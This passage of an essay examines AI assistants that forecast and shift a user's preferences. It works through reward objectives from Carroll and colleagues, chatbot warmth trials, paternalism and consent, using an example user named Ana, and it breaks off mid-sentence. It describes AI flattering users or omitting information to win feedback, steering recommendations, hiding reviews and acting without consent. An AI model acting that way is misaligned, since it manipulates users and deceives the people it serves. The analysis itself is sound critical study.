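Real-time reward favours going for the same reason that it favours converting Bob. Ana loses 10 in the first year and gains 25 in the second, so an assistant with a one-year horizon would leave her at home, while one with a two-year horizon would try to get her to go. Carroll and colleagues think real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time.

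Under **final reward**, the later self judges everything. This is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it scores Ana's first year abroad at 85, although she would have valued it at only 50 while she was living it. If she was homesick that year, that would count only as much as her later self cared about it.

Like any rule based on later approval, it also doesn't favour aid work in particular. If the assistant could convince Ana that nowhere outside her city was worth seeing, so that she came to value a year at home at 100, two years at home would score 200, more than the 170 for going abroad.

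Assistants in use today may have a similar incentive. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can win these comparisons by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out information that would have lowered its score.

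**Initial reward** seems safer because it scores the assistant's actions by the person's initial values, so the assistant gains nothing from changing them. However, it locks those values in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants. It will keep showing them to him, and if he later loses interest by chance, it will try to revive his interest because its actions are still scored by his old values. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since Bob will ask for more of the same if he still believes the theories when the developers ask him.

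The same could happen to Ana without any conspiracy theories. If a colleague got her interested in aid work next spring, an assistant with this objective would still score a year abroad at 50 and a year at home at 60, so it would do best by talking her out of aid work.

Maximising initial reward can mean changing someone into a person who dislikes his own life. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10 by his new values. Under initial reward, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, because only his original ambition counts.

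**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by using the values the person would have had without the assistant. In the table, Ana's values would have stayed the same without it. Suppose instead that she had a probability p of acquiring the aid worker's values by the second year anyway, perhaps through a friend. A second year abroad is then worth 50 + 35p on average, and a second year at home is worth 60 − 20p. Going scores 100 + 35p in total and staying scores 120 − 20p, so going scores higher if p is more than about 36%.

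If p is 50%, the assistant should therefore try to get Ana to go now, although there is an even chance that she would never have wanted to. It would be justifying a change it causes by the chance that the change would have happened anyway. The result also depends on p, which nobody can observe for one person. The commenter on Ammann's essay defends this approach as a way to limit the harm a system can do, but accepts that it might prevent beneficial changes. The approach would also push Derek into poetry if his ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

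Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence. This prevents manipulation, but since influence includes changing beliefs, it could also prevent the assistant from telling Ana anything that might alter what she wants. Myopic reward has the same weakness as the clickbait recommender. With privileged reward, the designer has to decide in advance which version of Ana is right, which is the question the objective was supposed to answer. Pettigrew's weighted average would face a similar problem if the assistant chose the weights.

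### When every possible self has a veto

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, limits the system to policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every reward function the person could come to have scores them at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy scores higher on one of those reward functions without scoring lower on another. The system could then influence people, but only in ways they would accept whichever of those reward functions they came to have.

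Going abroad passes by the aid worker's values, under which two years away scores 170 and two years at home scores 80. It fails by Ana's present values, under which the scores are 100 and 120. Failing by one set of values rules it out, however large the gain by the other. Doing nothing always passes, because policies are compared against it. In Bob's case it is the only policy that passes, since every exposure lowers the score by 100 under his original values.

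The rule can also stop the assistant from doing what Ana asks. Suppose she tells it to put down a deposit on a flat in her city. This is worth 10 to her now but −5 by the aid worker's values, because it would make leaving more expensive. The assistant would have to refuse, even though Ana may never become the aid worker, because it is enough that she could. The assistant could still renew Ana's passport if that were good by both sets of values.

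A more capable assistant might be allowed to do even less, because each life it learned to bring about could add an objection to something it was previously allowed to do. If it could lead Ana into a religious order or a life at sea, for example, the selves she would become there would also have a veto.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may permit only inaction, and suggest that people should then consider whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a rule this cautious makes alignment trivial unless designers also say how to evaluate changes in preferences. That seems right for an assistant like Ana's. The rule is good for identifying help that nobody could object to, but most of the help people want involves choosing one way of living over another.

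None of the eight objectives directly accounts for how the assistant brings a change about. The assistant could describe the post to Ana honestly or hide the bad reviews, and the two methods could score the same if she ended up in the same place with the same values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how her own preferences change.

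### Evidence that AI shifts what people want

The strongest evidence of such influence on these questions comes from randomised trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, which joke, claim to have feelings and show a personal interest in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in different amounts.

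The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to the colder ones. The difference was 5.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their intentions at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised the intention by 7.5 points. In the single-conversation trial, warmth made a difference of only 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

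People's enjoyment changed in the opposite direction. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. They also became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

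The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. If a system had treated rising demand as proof that it had correctly predicted what people would value, it would have counted these results as a success.

The trials are limited evidence of an induced preference shift. They mainly compare warm AI with cold AI, whereas the do-nothing baseline would be no AI at all. The people who had only one conversation are closer to that baseline, but the researchers didn't randomly assign participants between the two trials. The researchers also measured stated intentions, and only about AI companionship. They set the warmth themselves, so the results show that AI can shift preferences, but not that a system would learn to do so for its own reward.

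Ordinary training could still favour this kind of warmth, because developers typically collect people's preferences after single interactions, when warm AI is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. On their scale from −1 to +1, the median 2025 model scored about 0.28, and the effects on attachment and future demand were largest at around 0.5.

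Other experiments come closer to a do-nothing baseline, or show influence that most people would welcome. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which some people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effects lasted at least two months. This change is the reverse of Bob's, but it counts as influence under the same definition.

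These studies show that AI systems can change attitudes and desires by modest amounts over weeks or months. They don't show that an assistant could turn someone who wants to stay at home into someone who values aid work. But if Ana's assistant could nudge her into taking the post, two years abroad might lead her to value the work.

### Limiting how far an assistant may move someone

One response is to let the assistant influence preferences but limit how much. *Constructive Alignment* proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. The gap at any time must stay below a cap, δ<sub>max</sub>, and the sum of the gaps over the period must stay within a budget, B.

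Suppose Ana's interest in working abroad would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 22, 25 and 29 over three months. The gaps are 2, 5 and 9, a total of 16. If the cap on each month's gap is 6 and the budget for the total is 20, the assistant stays within the budget but breaks the cap in the third month. If the cap were 10 and Ana's interest stayed at 29, the fourth month's gap of 9 would bring the total to 25 and break the budget, even if the assistant did nothing more. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes, including those Ana welcomes.

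The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far Ana's interest can be from the baseline at any time. With a cap of 6, an assistant could raise her interest by 5 points in one afternoon but couldn't raise it by 9 over ten years. A speed limit would apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next.

Comparing averages also misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a policy is equally likely to raise Ana's interest by 15 points or lower it by 15. Her expected interest is still 20, so the formula gives an influence of zero, even though her interest is certain to change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the paths her values might take.

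The proposal also requires that the person, judging by her preferences at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened. On its own, this requirement would have much the same weakness as final reward, since the assistant could change her preferences so that she approved. Combining it with a limit on influence is better, because the assistant can't get her approval by transforming her, though it could still do so by changing her a little if that was enough.

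Someone also has to choose the baseline and the limits. The paper suggests that for an educational system, a human tutor might be a better baseline than no intervention. It also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. It doesn't specify how large the cap and the budget should be. A forecast can't determine this, because it predicts how much Ana is likely to change, not how much an assistant should be allowed to change her.

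### Anchoring to the past and updating with the user

It might seem safer to tie the assistant to what Ana wanted before it could influence her. But holding someone to her past preferences also shapes her, as the lock-in examples show. Tomašev and colleagues estimate how large this effect could be in their model of users and assistants. When the social environment changes at a constant speed v, the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind it:

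Lag = (1 + α/λ) × v/w

Here w is how quickly the user adapts to the environment on her own. As before, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is the speed at which its record of her values updates. With the paper's default settings of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, a user without an assistant lags by 0.04. The default assistant, with α and λ both at 0.1, doubles this to 0.08. If the record updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048.

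Tomašev and colleagues warn that such rapid adjustment could make a real system unstable. They also simulate an assistant that weakens its pull when the user is far from the values her environment rewards, which helps users adapt after a sudden change. But the assistant has to know what those values are. The simulation specifies them, whereas for Ana, someone would have to decide whether her circumstances call for a career at home or a life abroad.

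Updating quickly also makes it easier for the assistant to mistake its own influence for Ana's wishes. If its digest makes her keener on aid work, an up-to-date record will reflect that, and the assistant will send her more articles. A record updated slowly would take longer to reflect that change, but it would take just as long to reflect a change that began with her colleague. To treat the two differently, the assistant would have to track where Ana's new interest came from as well as how strong it is.

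Ana might not notice the problem, because an assistant that had changed her values and then updated its record of them would seem to understand her perfectly. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their current values, even if both have drifted from what would serve them well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch that does arise.

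### When a change in values is illegitimate

Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happens. The change is illegitimate if she can't direct it and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes her ability to do so. On this view, recommender systems can cause illegitimate change because users play no meaningful part in the process. The order of the recommendations and the pull of certain kinds of content change what users want, whether or not the content relates to their values.

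Ammann's account gives different results from a limit on the size of the change. If Ana hears about the post, talks to people who have done it, spends a month there and decides to stay, her values may change enormously while she remains in charge throughout. The morning digest might change them much less, but she doesn't know that the assistant chose the articles because of a forecast, so she has no reason to question the selection. The digest would be objectionable on Ammann's account, but a limit on the size of the change might well allow it.

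A person's ability to correct course is harder to judge once their values have begun to change. Bob can stop reading about conspiracy theories at any time, but after his conversion he doesn't want to. The participants who wanted their chatbot more while liking it less could presumably have stopped using it too. So to be able to correct course, Ana would need to be free to leave, to know what the assistant was doing while she still had the values that might lead her to object, and to keep hearing from people who could give her reasons to turn back.

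## Paternalism and the consent of earlier and later selves

Ana could accept a great deal of influence if she had agreed to it. An assistant that acts on its forecast without asking her usually relies instead on the belief that it is doing her good. Philosophers call this paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes it as interference with a person against their will, which the interferer justifies by claiming that the person will be better off or safer.

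Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* mainly discusses laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets. An assistant rarely forces anyone to do anything, so a broader definition suits it better. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* counts an act as paternalistic if it limits someone's liberty or interferes with their decision-making, if it goes against their will or ignores what they value, and if it aims at their own good. Withholding information and failing to act can both count.

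Ana's assistant can mention the aid post and leave the rest to her without being paternalistic. It would be paternalistic if it hid the bad reviews for her own good, or if, also for her own good, it didn't tell her about the deadline for a promotion because she would find it easier to leave if she weren't promoted. If it did these things because the aid agency pays for recruits, it would be manipulating her, but not paternalistically, because nobody would be acting for her good.

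### Correcting means and replacing ends

In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wants the wine but doesn't want to die, so anyone who knocked the cup out of her hand would serve her own wishes. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, uses her as an easy case of a mistaken choice. Pettigrew calls people who approve only of this sort of help "means paternalists", since they would correct how someone pursues her ends but leave the ends alone. "Ends paternalists" would also push her towards ends they consider better than her own.

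Dworkin gives the example of a driver who knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt but insists that the bother of fastening it outweighs them. Dworkin thinks this is irrational, partly because the driver would admit after a serious crash that the bother hadn't been so bad. The crash would make him take the danger seriously, but it wouldn't change his values, because he already cared about his health. Ana, by contrast, would be looking back with values she doesn't have yet, so her later approval wouldn't show that she is now choosing a poor means to her own ends.

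Pettigrew divides means paternalism further because people often haven't decided what their ends are. The table applies his division to Ana and adds ends paternalism in the last row.

| State of the end | Example | Who sets the end |
|---|---|---|
| Already set | Ana wants to save for retirement but forgets the form | Ana |
| Unset, but she would set it a particular way | She has never thought about volunteering at weekends, and would want to if she did | Ana, if the guess is right |
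| Unset, with no fact about how she would set it | Whether she wants a quieter life depends on how someone asks | The assistant |
| Set the other way | She has heard about the aid post and wants to stay | The assistant, against Ana |

Ana's wish to keep her job and stay in her city belongs in the last row. An assistant that pushes her towards the post is replacing an end she has. She may never have settled how much her later self should count, and on that question Pettigrew allows a nudge only if she would choose weights that favour taking the post.

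Soft paternalism doesn't justify interfering with Ana's choice either. According to Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998), it permits interference only when a person's choice isn't substantially voluntary. Ana wasn't drunk, frightened or misinformed when she declined.

### Agreement in advance

Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Once a month, show me something I would never have picked." This gives the assistant standing permission to surprise her, so it needs no further justification for bringing up aid work. Ana still decides what to do about it.

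An instruction from Ana that binds her later self is much stronger. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sing. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse to untie him even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he gave the order to guard against that change. Ana might say, "If I ask to come home in the first three months, don't book the flight."

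The crew's choice is easy to defend because the enchantment ends once the ship has passed. Ulysses then returns to his earlier judgment and is glad that they obeyed his order. Ana's instruction could likewise protect her from acting on a bout of homesickness. But after two months she might have discovered that the project is badly run and that she is no use there. She would then know more when she asked for the flight than she did when she forbade it.

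When a person's opinions conflict, Joel Feinberg proposes following the most voluntary one. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tests this proposal by imagining a creature that is muddled all its life except for five lucid minutes, during which it orders that nobody ever let it wear its favourite red hat again. It is hard to believe that this order should bind the creature for the rest of its life. Greater clarity may give an opinion extra weight, but not unlimited authority over a life that, in effect, someone else has to live.

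Chwang also observes that people may back out of some agreements more freely than others. A man who has signed a contract to sell his Beatles albums has a fairly weak claim to change his mind the next day. Someone who has agreed to sex can refuse at any moment, regardless of the earlier agreement. Agreements about where Ana lives and what she comes to care about seem more like the agreement to have sex than the contract to sell albums. An assistant might hold her to an instruction about junk food for an evening, but it would need far more than an old instruction to justify keeping her abroad when she wants to leave.

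Another question is whether Ana can consent to something she can't picture. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a competent person who consents voluntarily needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the request is. On this view, Ana can agree to two years of aid work without knowing what it would be like, just as people agree to operations they have never had. But if she told the assistant, "Change me in whatever way you think best," it would be unclear what she was agreeing to, because the assistant would decide that later.

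### Approval given afterwards

Dworkin compares a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will later see the point of them. He thinks parents may interfere because children lack some of the capacities they need to make fully rational decisions. The child's expected approval limits that power. Ana has those capacities, so an assistant doesn't have a parent's power to interfere with her, and betting on her later approval doesn't give it that power.

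*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) bases a general theory of justified paternalism on actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes a version in which it is enough that a person explicitly consents before or after the interference, or is afterwards disposed to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. If this is right, an accurate forecast of Ana's later consent could justify a good deal of interference.

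Critics replied that nobody can consent to what has already happened, and that a person might die before consenting. Chwang answers that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do after the event. He says early death is a problem only if we judge an intervention by what actually happens, and by that standard prior consent can fail too, as when a surgeon relies on forged consent. If we judge it by what the intervener could reasonably expect, bad luck undermines neither prior nor later consent.

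Chwang's definition separates consent from gratitude. A prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad it happened and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag. Similarly, Ana could love her life abroad and still demand that the company be held accountable for getting her there without her knowledge. A forecast that she would value the post is therefore not a forecast that she would consent to what the assistant did.

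The assistant would also need to be confident in its forecast. With the accuracy and base rate used earlier, half of the people it predicted would come to value the post never would. Under Chwang's standard of reasonable expectation, those odds are too low to establish consent.

A more serious difficulty, which the "as judged by themselves" test also faced, is that an intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. A mad scientist could brainwash passers-by into consenting to whatever he had done to them. Chwang replies that if someone held an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion should count for more than the one that replaced it. If someone had no earlier opinion, as with a child growing up in a cult, Chwang rejects the approval if its cause bypassed the person's reasoning. He adds that brainwashing can spoil prior consent too, so it is not an objection to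 subsequent consent in particular.

Neither reply fits Ana's case well. She would change her mind without being brainwashed, by doing the work and thinking about it, which looks like a fairly respectable way to form an opinion. But she had an opinion before she left, and she would hold the new one only because the assistant overrode the old one. Chwang's first reply seems to favour her refusal, although he wrote it with brainwashing in mind. His second might excuse the assistant, but he admits that he leaves unclear which causes are acceptable.

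Prior consent also differs from later approval in its source. An experience can't produce a person's prior consent to it, because it hasn't happened yet. Prior consent can be forged or won by flattery, but honest cases are easy to find. When an experience changes a person's values, approval based on the new values comes only from that experience.

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, find a milder version of this problem in cafeterias. Researchers have proposed smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and have noted that customers are just as satisfied. But people also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat, so small plates may introduce a bias instead of removing one. Customers' satisfaction doesn't show which happened, because nobody established beforehand what they wanted to eat. Fabian and Dold conclude that treating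 later approval as sufficient permits a stronger kind of paternalism than defenders of nudging intended.

What a person says after an interference still affects whether it would be right to interfere again. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses someone whom a bystander stops from crossing an unsafe bridge. If the person then condemns the interference, the bystander hasn't done wrong, provided that the bystander had no way of knowing the person's view, but interfering again would be wrong. Ana has already told her assistant what she thinks, so it can't excuse even a first interference by saying it didn't know.

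### A later self who exists only if Ana goes

The assistant can't speak for the aid worker Ana would become in the way a lawyer speaks for a client who is overseas. The client exists whatever the court decides. The aid worker will exist only if Ana goes, so if Ana stays, nobody will have missed a chance to be heard.

There will instead be a woman who stayed, and who may have finished the project at work and spent two more years near her father. She would have as much to say in favour of her life as the aid worker would in favour of hers. An assistant that presents only the aid worker's view has already chosen between them. If it found the post by searching through 100 possible lives, many of the other selves in those lives would also approve of how they had turned out.

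Ana will probably reach seventy whether or not she goes abroad, and either way she will need money and tolerable health. Dworkin suggests that people want some goods, such as health, in order to pursue their own good, however they conceive of it. An assistant that reminds Ana about her pension can therefore claim to speak for her older self without deciding what kind of person she will become. It can't claim this when it appeals to a taste for constant travel, which she may develop only if she goes abroad.

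People do consider those whose existence depends on their decisions, as when couples save money for children they haven't conceived. Similarly, if Ana is going, the assistant should care how she will fare there, for example by checking that the agency pays for medical care. It doesn't follow that she should go for the sake of the aid worker she would become. Some philosophers think the prospect of a good life is a reason to bring about the person who would live it, but the Ana who stays at home could have a good life too. The fair comparison is between the two lives, as in Pettigrew's weighted average.

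### What Ana would have agreed to

Dworkin also appeals to hypothetical consent, asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He thinks they would want some protection against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, and he mentions the waiting period for couples who file for divorce. Van De Veer suggests calling such consent "Hypothetical Atemporal Consent", since the person need not agree at any actual time.

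Insurance of this kind would do little to support the assistant's case. Of Ana's two options, only the aid post would uproot her, so a policy against drastic decisions would be more likely to delay her departure than to bring it about. Staying can also close off possibilities, but usually more slowly and with more chances to reconsider.

The assistant might argue that Ana would agree to go if she understood the change. If this means that going is what her present values would favor once she was informed, it is probably false, because she has already heard the forecast, believed it and said no. It could also mean that she would agree if she understood the life the way someone who has lived it does. But a person with that understanding may already have the new values, in which case her agreement would amount to approval given after the change.

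Ben-Moshe describes a case in which the appeal to hypothetical judgement is more plausible. Mr R., a 42-year-old rider paralysed by a fall, asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can argue that the trauma has cut him off from values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern judges the request by the patient's own values. Such a refusal is easier to justify than giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness on the grounds that society thinks his religion is mistaken, though Mr R. might well resent it just as much.

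Evidence about someone's true self usually comes from her past, as it does for Mr R., while evidence about her ideal self, the person she could become, usually comes from the future. Ana's past supports staying. For Ben-Moshe, Ana's ideal self is only Ana with a fuller imagination or more coherent values. It also matters whether she could recognise that self's authority by thinking things over, or only through a "nonrational conversion". Two years abroad would probably involve some of each, since she would learn things and reason about them, but also make friends, form habits and lose touch with what she had liked about home.

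The person may have no existing preference for the assistant to discover. Hausman argues that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, rather than consulting a ranking they already have. For example, many employees join a pension scheme if joining is the default and stay out if it isn't, and they may be content either way. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that whether the usual ideal conditions, such as calm reflection and full information, are ideal for a person depends on what she values about her own judgement. Somebody who trusts the decisions she makes in the heat of the moment could reasonably say that her calm self doesn't represent her.

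Hypothetical consent is useful when actual consent is unavailable. A stranger who sees someone step onto a collapsing bridge may have no time to ask, and an unconscious patient can't answer. But Ana's assistant can ask her. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that she would agree to something, it can find out in a minute, and if she refuses, the estimate doesn't justify going ahead. Dworkin holds that an authority must use the least restrictive way of achieving its purpose, even at great expense, and asking Ana takes her assistant almost no effort.

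Pettigrew mentions that some nudges work only if people don't notice them, because people who know about a nudge may resist it. That could explain why a government applies the test hypothetically instead of asking people. But it is a weak reason for an assistant that talks to Ana every day not to ask her.

### Asking Ana how she wants to change

Ana can't say what she will value in two years, but she can say something about how she would like to change. Franklin and colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also have preference-change preferences, which concern how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to come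 to like mushrooms through a friend's cooking, but furious if a supermarket caused the same change by hiding them in his food.

An assistant can ask Ana now whether she would like to care less about her career, whether she would mind if reading about other lives changed her views, and whether it would matter to her that software had chosen what she read. She can answer these questions without imagining the aid post.

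Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should tell users how a recommendation might change their preferences and ask whether they are comfortable with that. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they see it. Ratings don't predict how a film will affect a particular viewer, and an assistant's warning would have to be limited in the same way, because nobody has shown that an assistant can predict how two years of reading would change Ana. The assistant could at least tell her that a series of articles comes mostly from people who gave up their careers and don't regret it.

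Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they also see a loophole. A system allowed to change only the preferences that users want changed could first influence which ones they want changed. For example, Ana's assistant might spend a year persuading her that open-minded people welcome disruption, then ask whether she would welcome some disruption in her own life.

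Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Ana may sincerely say that she would like to be more adventurous. That gives the assistant a reason to suggest a different holiday, but it doesn't override her refusal to leave her job.

A useful permission would therefore be fairly specific. Ana could say, "Until June, show me one job or course a month that I wouldn't have picked. Tell me why you chose it and who gains if I take it. Don't apply for anything, and leave my father out of it." This sets the subject, the method, how far the assistant may go and one matter it must avoid. She should also know how to stop it with a word, because a permission that is hard to withdraw soon starts to hold her to it after she has changed her mind, as the ropes held Odysseus.

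The permission should expire on its set date without Ana having to act. It should expire earlier if her circumstances change in a way she didn't foresee, such as her father falling ill, or if the assistant starts to affect parts of her life she never mentioned. Her silence shouldn't renew it, because after months she may have stopped noticing the assistant's influence.

Asking Ana to renew her consent is awkward because the assistant may have helped form the preferences she now answers with. It would help to show her what she said at the start, and to pause the suggestions for a month before asking again. She could then see how much her preferences had changed and say whether she had meant them to. Neither step would restore the preferences she had a year ago, and she may have changed in ways she is right to welcome.

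### Teachers, therapists and friends

A rule against ever changing what people want would forbid many kinds of influence that people value. Schools shape children's goals for years before the children could agree to it. Patients go to therapists to change what they want, often without knowing what they will want instead. And many people owe a career or a marriage to a friend who kept bringing it up.

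In Fabian and Dold's account, a push can help because people work out what suits them by choosing, noticing how it feels and adjusting. In their example, someone who hopes to be an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She keeps finding excuses to skip the gym but loves the course, and may discover that she would rather do research on the ground. Preferences formed this way are more stable than those that depend on the framing of a choice. A person who tries nothing new gets no such feedback, and Ana's settled preference for home may be partly due to her never having tested it.

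Hausman defends some interventions without claiming to know anyone's hidden preferences. Prudent rules of thumb, such as saving for old age, hold for most people most of the time, so making prudent choices easier will help many and do little harm. This is a reasonable argument for a pension default but a much weaker one for aid work, because there is no rule of thumb that people with good jobs and ageing fathers should leave for two years.

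The familiar cases also meet conditions that Ana's doesn't. Dworkin compares the argument for compulsory schooling to his argument for health, because education helps children whatever they later decide to pursue. Therapy patients usually ask for help with a problem they recognise, and they can stop going. Ana hasn't complained of any problem, and the forecast favours one particular life.

Friends are the closest comparison, because they give unasked advice about this sort of thing. Ana knows her friend's history and prejudices, can argue back, and has other friends who disagree. If a friend secretly sent off an application for her, Ana might thank her but warn her never to do it again. But a friend advises only a few people, and no company tells her what to recommend.

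### From governments to companies

Pettigrew objects to letting governments set people's undetermined ends, but not simply because this violates autonomy. Most liberals accept that families, friends and the media help shape everyone's ends. Many therefore hold that autonomy requires only that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they came to have them. A man whom the government has nudged into adopting a child may well meet that standard, because he loves the child.

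Pettigrew thinks the nudge is still wrong because of who gave it. A government that may shape its citizens' ends is abusing its power, as it would be if it put party propaganda in schools. He leaves open whether the objection is a matter of principle or a practical worry that such power tends to end badly by the citizens' own standards. He suggests the objection may apply more generally to "an actor with very significant power over my life".

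A company that runs assistants can have power of this kind. Suppose one firm's product advises five million people, and small adjustments raise the share who move abroad for work from 1% to 2%. That is 50,000 extra moves. Someone who moved couldn't tell whether she was one of them, because half of those who went would have gone anyway. This influence would also be harder for others to notice than propaganda in schools, because an assistant's suggestions are private and differ for each user, while a whole class gets the same propaganda and parents can read the textbooks.

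The comparison with government has limits. A company can't tax or imprison anyone, its users chose it, and they can switch to a competitor. Newspapers and churches openly try to shape what people value, and liberals don't usually want to stop them. If the objection is that the state in particular must stay neutral between ways of life, it doesn't obviously apply to a private firm.

The practical version applies much better. Leaving protects users only if they notice what is happening and still object to it, and a successful change in their values removes the objection. Switching is also harder when an assistant holds years of someone's mail and records of how she likes things done. Voters can remove a government, but users have no comparable say in how a company runs its assistant. How much this matters depends on the company's size and on whether it profits from the change. A small company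 that openly sells encouragement to travel has little power over Ana, but the company whose assistant handles her mail, money and calendar has a lot.

Individual permissions don't fully answer the objection. Even if all five million users had asked for a monthly surprise, the company would still decide which surprises to offer. If it favoured lives that require more paid services, each suggestion could still look reasonable to the person who received it. Only someone who compared suggestions across many users could detect the pattern, so the company would have to let outsiders compare them.

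Pettigrew is more willing to let governments act on ends that people haven't set but would set in a particular way. He thinks this restricts governments, because they can't give people preferences that those people wouldn't have chosen. The restriction is only as good as the evidence about what people would have chosen. A company that relied on this restriction would make the forecast, act on it and perhaps profit from the result, using a record of its users' later approval as proof. Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, adapting a maxim of criminal law: "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." A company's own forecast that its users would have agreed falls far short of that burden, especially when the company could have asked them.

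## Telling, showing, recommending or steering

Ana's assistant can do several things with its forecast besides hiding it or sending off an application. These acts differ in how far they pre-empt her, meaning how much has already happened by the time she gets to decide. The table lists them from least to most pre-emptive.

| Act | Example | What Ana still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staying silent | It plans the year she asked for and adds nothing | Think of the post herself |
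| Answering when asked | She asks whether she would like living abroad, and it tells her | Decide what the answer is worth |
| Volunteering the forecast | It brings up the aid post unasked | Decide whether to pursue the subject |
| Showing a later self | She talks to a simulated Ana who has been abroad | Judge a life that software has scripted |
| Recommending | "You should go" | Accept or reject a conclusion |
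| Steering | It puts aid posts at the top of every list | Notice, then resist |
| Acting | It sends the application | Undo it |

The order from telling to steering isn't a ranking from harmless to wrong. An assistant that keeps quiet about a promotion deadline to make it easier for Ana to leave treats her worse than one that openly tells her she should.

### Silence, answers and unasked forecasts

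If the assistant says nothing, its forecast can be wrong without affecting anyone. Silence also fits what Ana asked for. But in the earlier example, 20 out of 100 people like Ana would come to prize the post, and if the assistant never mentions it, they will hear about such work elsewhere or not at all. Silence is harder to defend once Ana gives the assistant an opening, for example by saying that she is bored and can't work out why.

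When Ana asks whether she would like living abroad, she consents to hearing a forecast, and even a fairly inaccurate one can be useful if the assistant states the odds. The assistant's most likely mistake is to give a forecast she didn't ask for, for example when she only wants to know how long a work visa takes.

Volunteering the forecast is more delicate, because people usually assume that someone who raises a subject unprompted thinks it matters. So "You might come to love this" sounds like advice even when the assistant means it as information. Still, a mistake does little harm. With the accuracy and base rate used earlier, the assistant would raise the post with 32 people in 100, and the 16 who would never have prized it would lose a few minutes each. The assistant can therefore reasonably mention a forecast that is far too weak to act on. But it shouldn't do so every week, since by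 the tenth time Ana would be learning nothing new and the assistant would be wearing her down.

Ana also set conditions, and the post breaks both of them. Unless she has given standing permission for surprises, the assistant can finish the plan she wanted and then ask whether she would like to hear about something outside it. If she says yes, it might continue like this:

> "It's a two-year aid post abroad. Most people with backgrounds like yours who did this kind of work said afterwards that they preferred it to their old lives. But nearly all of them had wanted to go, and you haven't said that you do. I'd guess there's about an even chance you'd come to prefer it, but nobody has tested how good I am at guesses like this. You would probably also care less about your career than you do now. This is a prediction about how you might change, so it doesn't mean you secretly want to go. I found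 this option by looking through about a hundred possible lives. If you'd rather leave it there, I won't bring it up again."

A bad version could use the same evidence:

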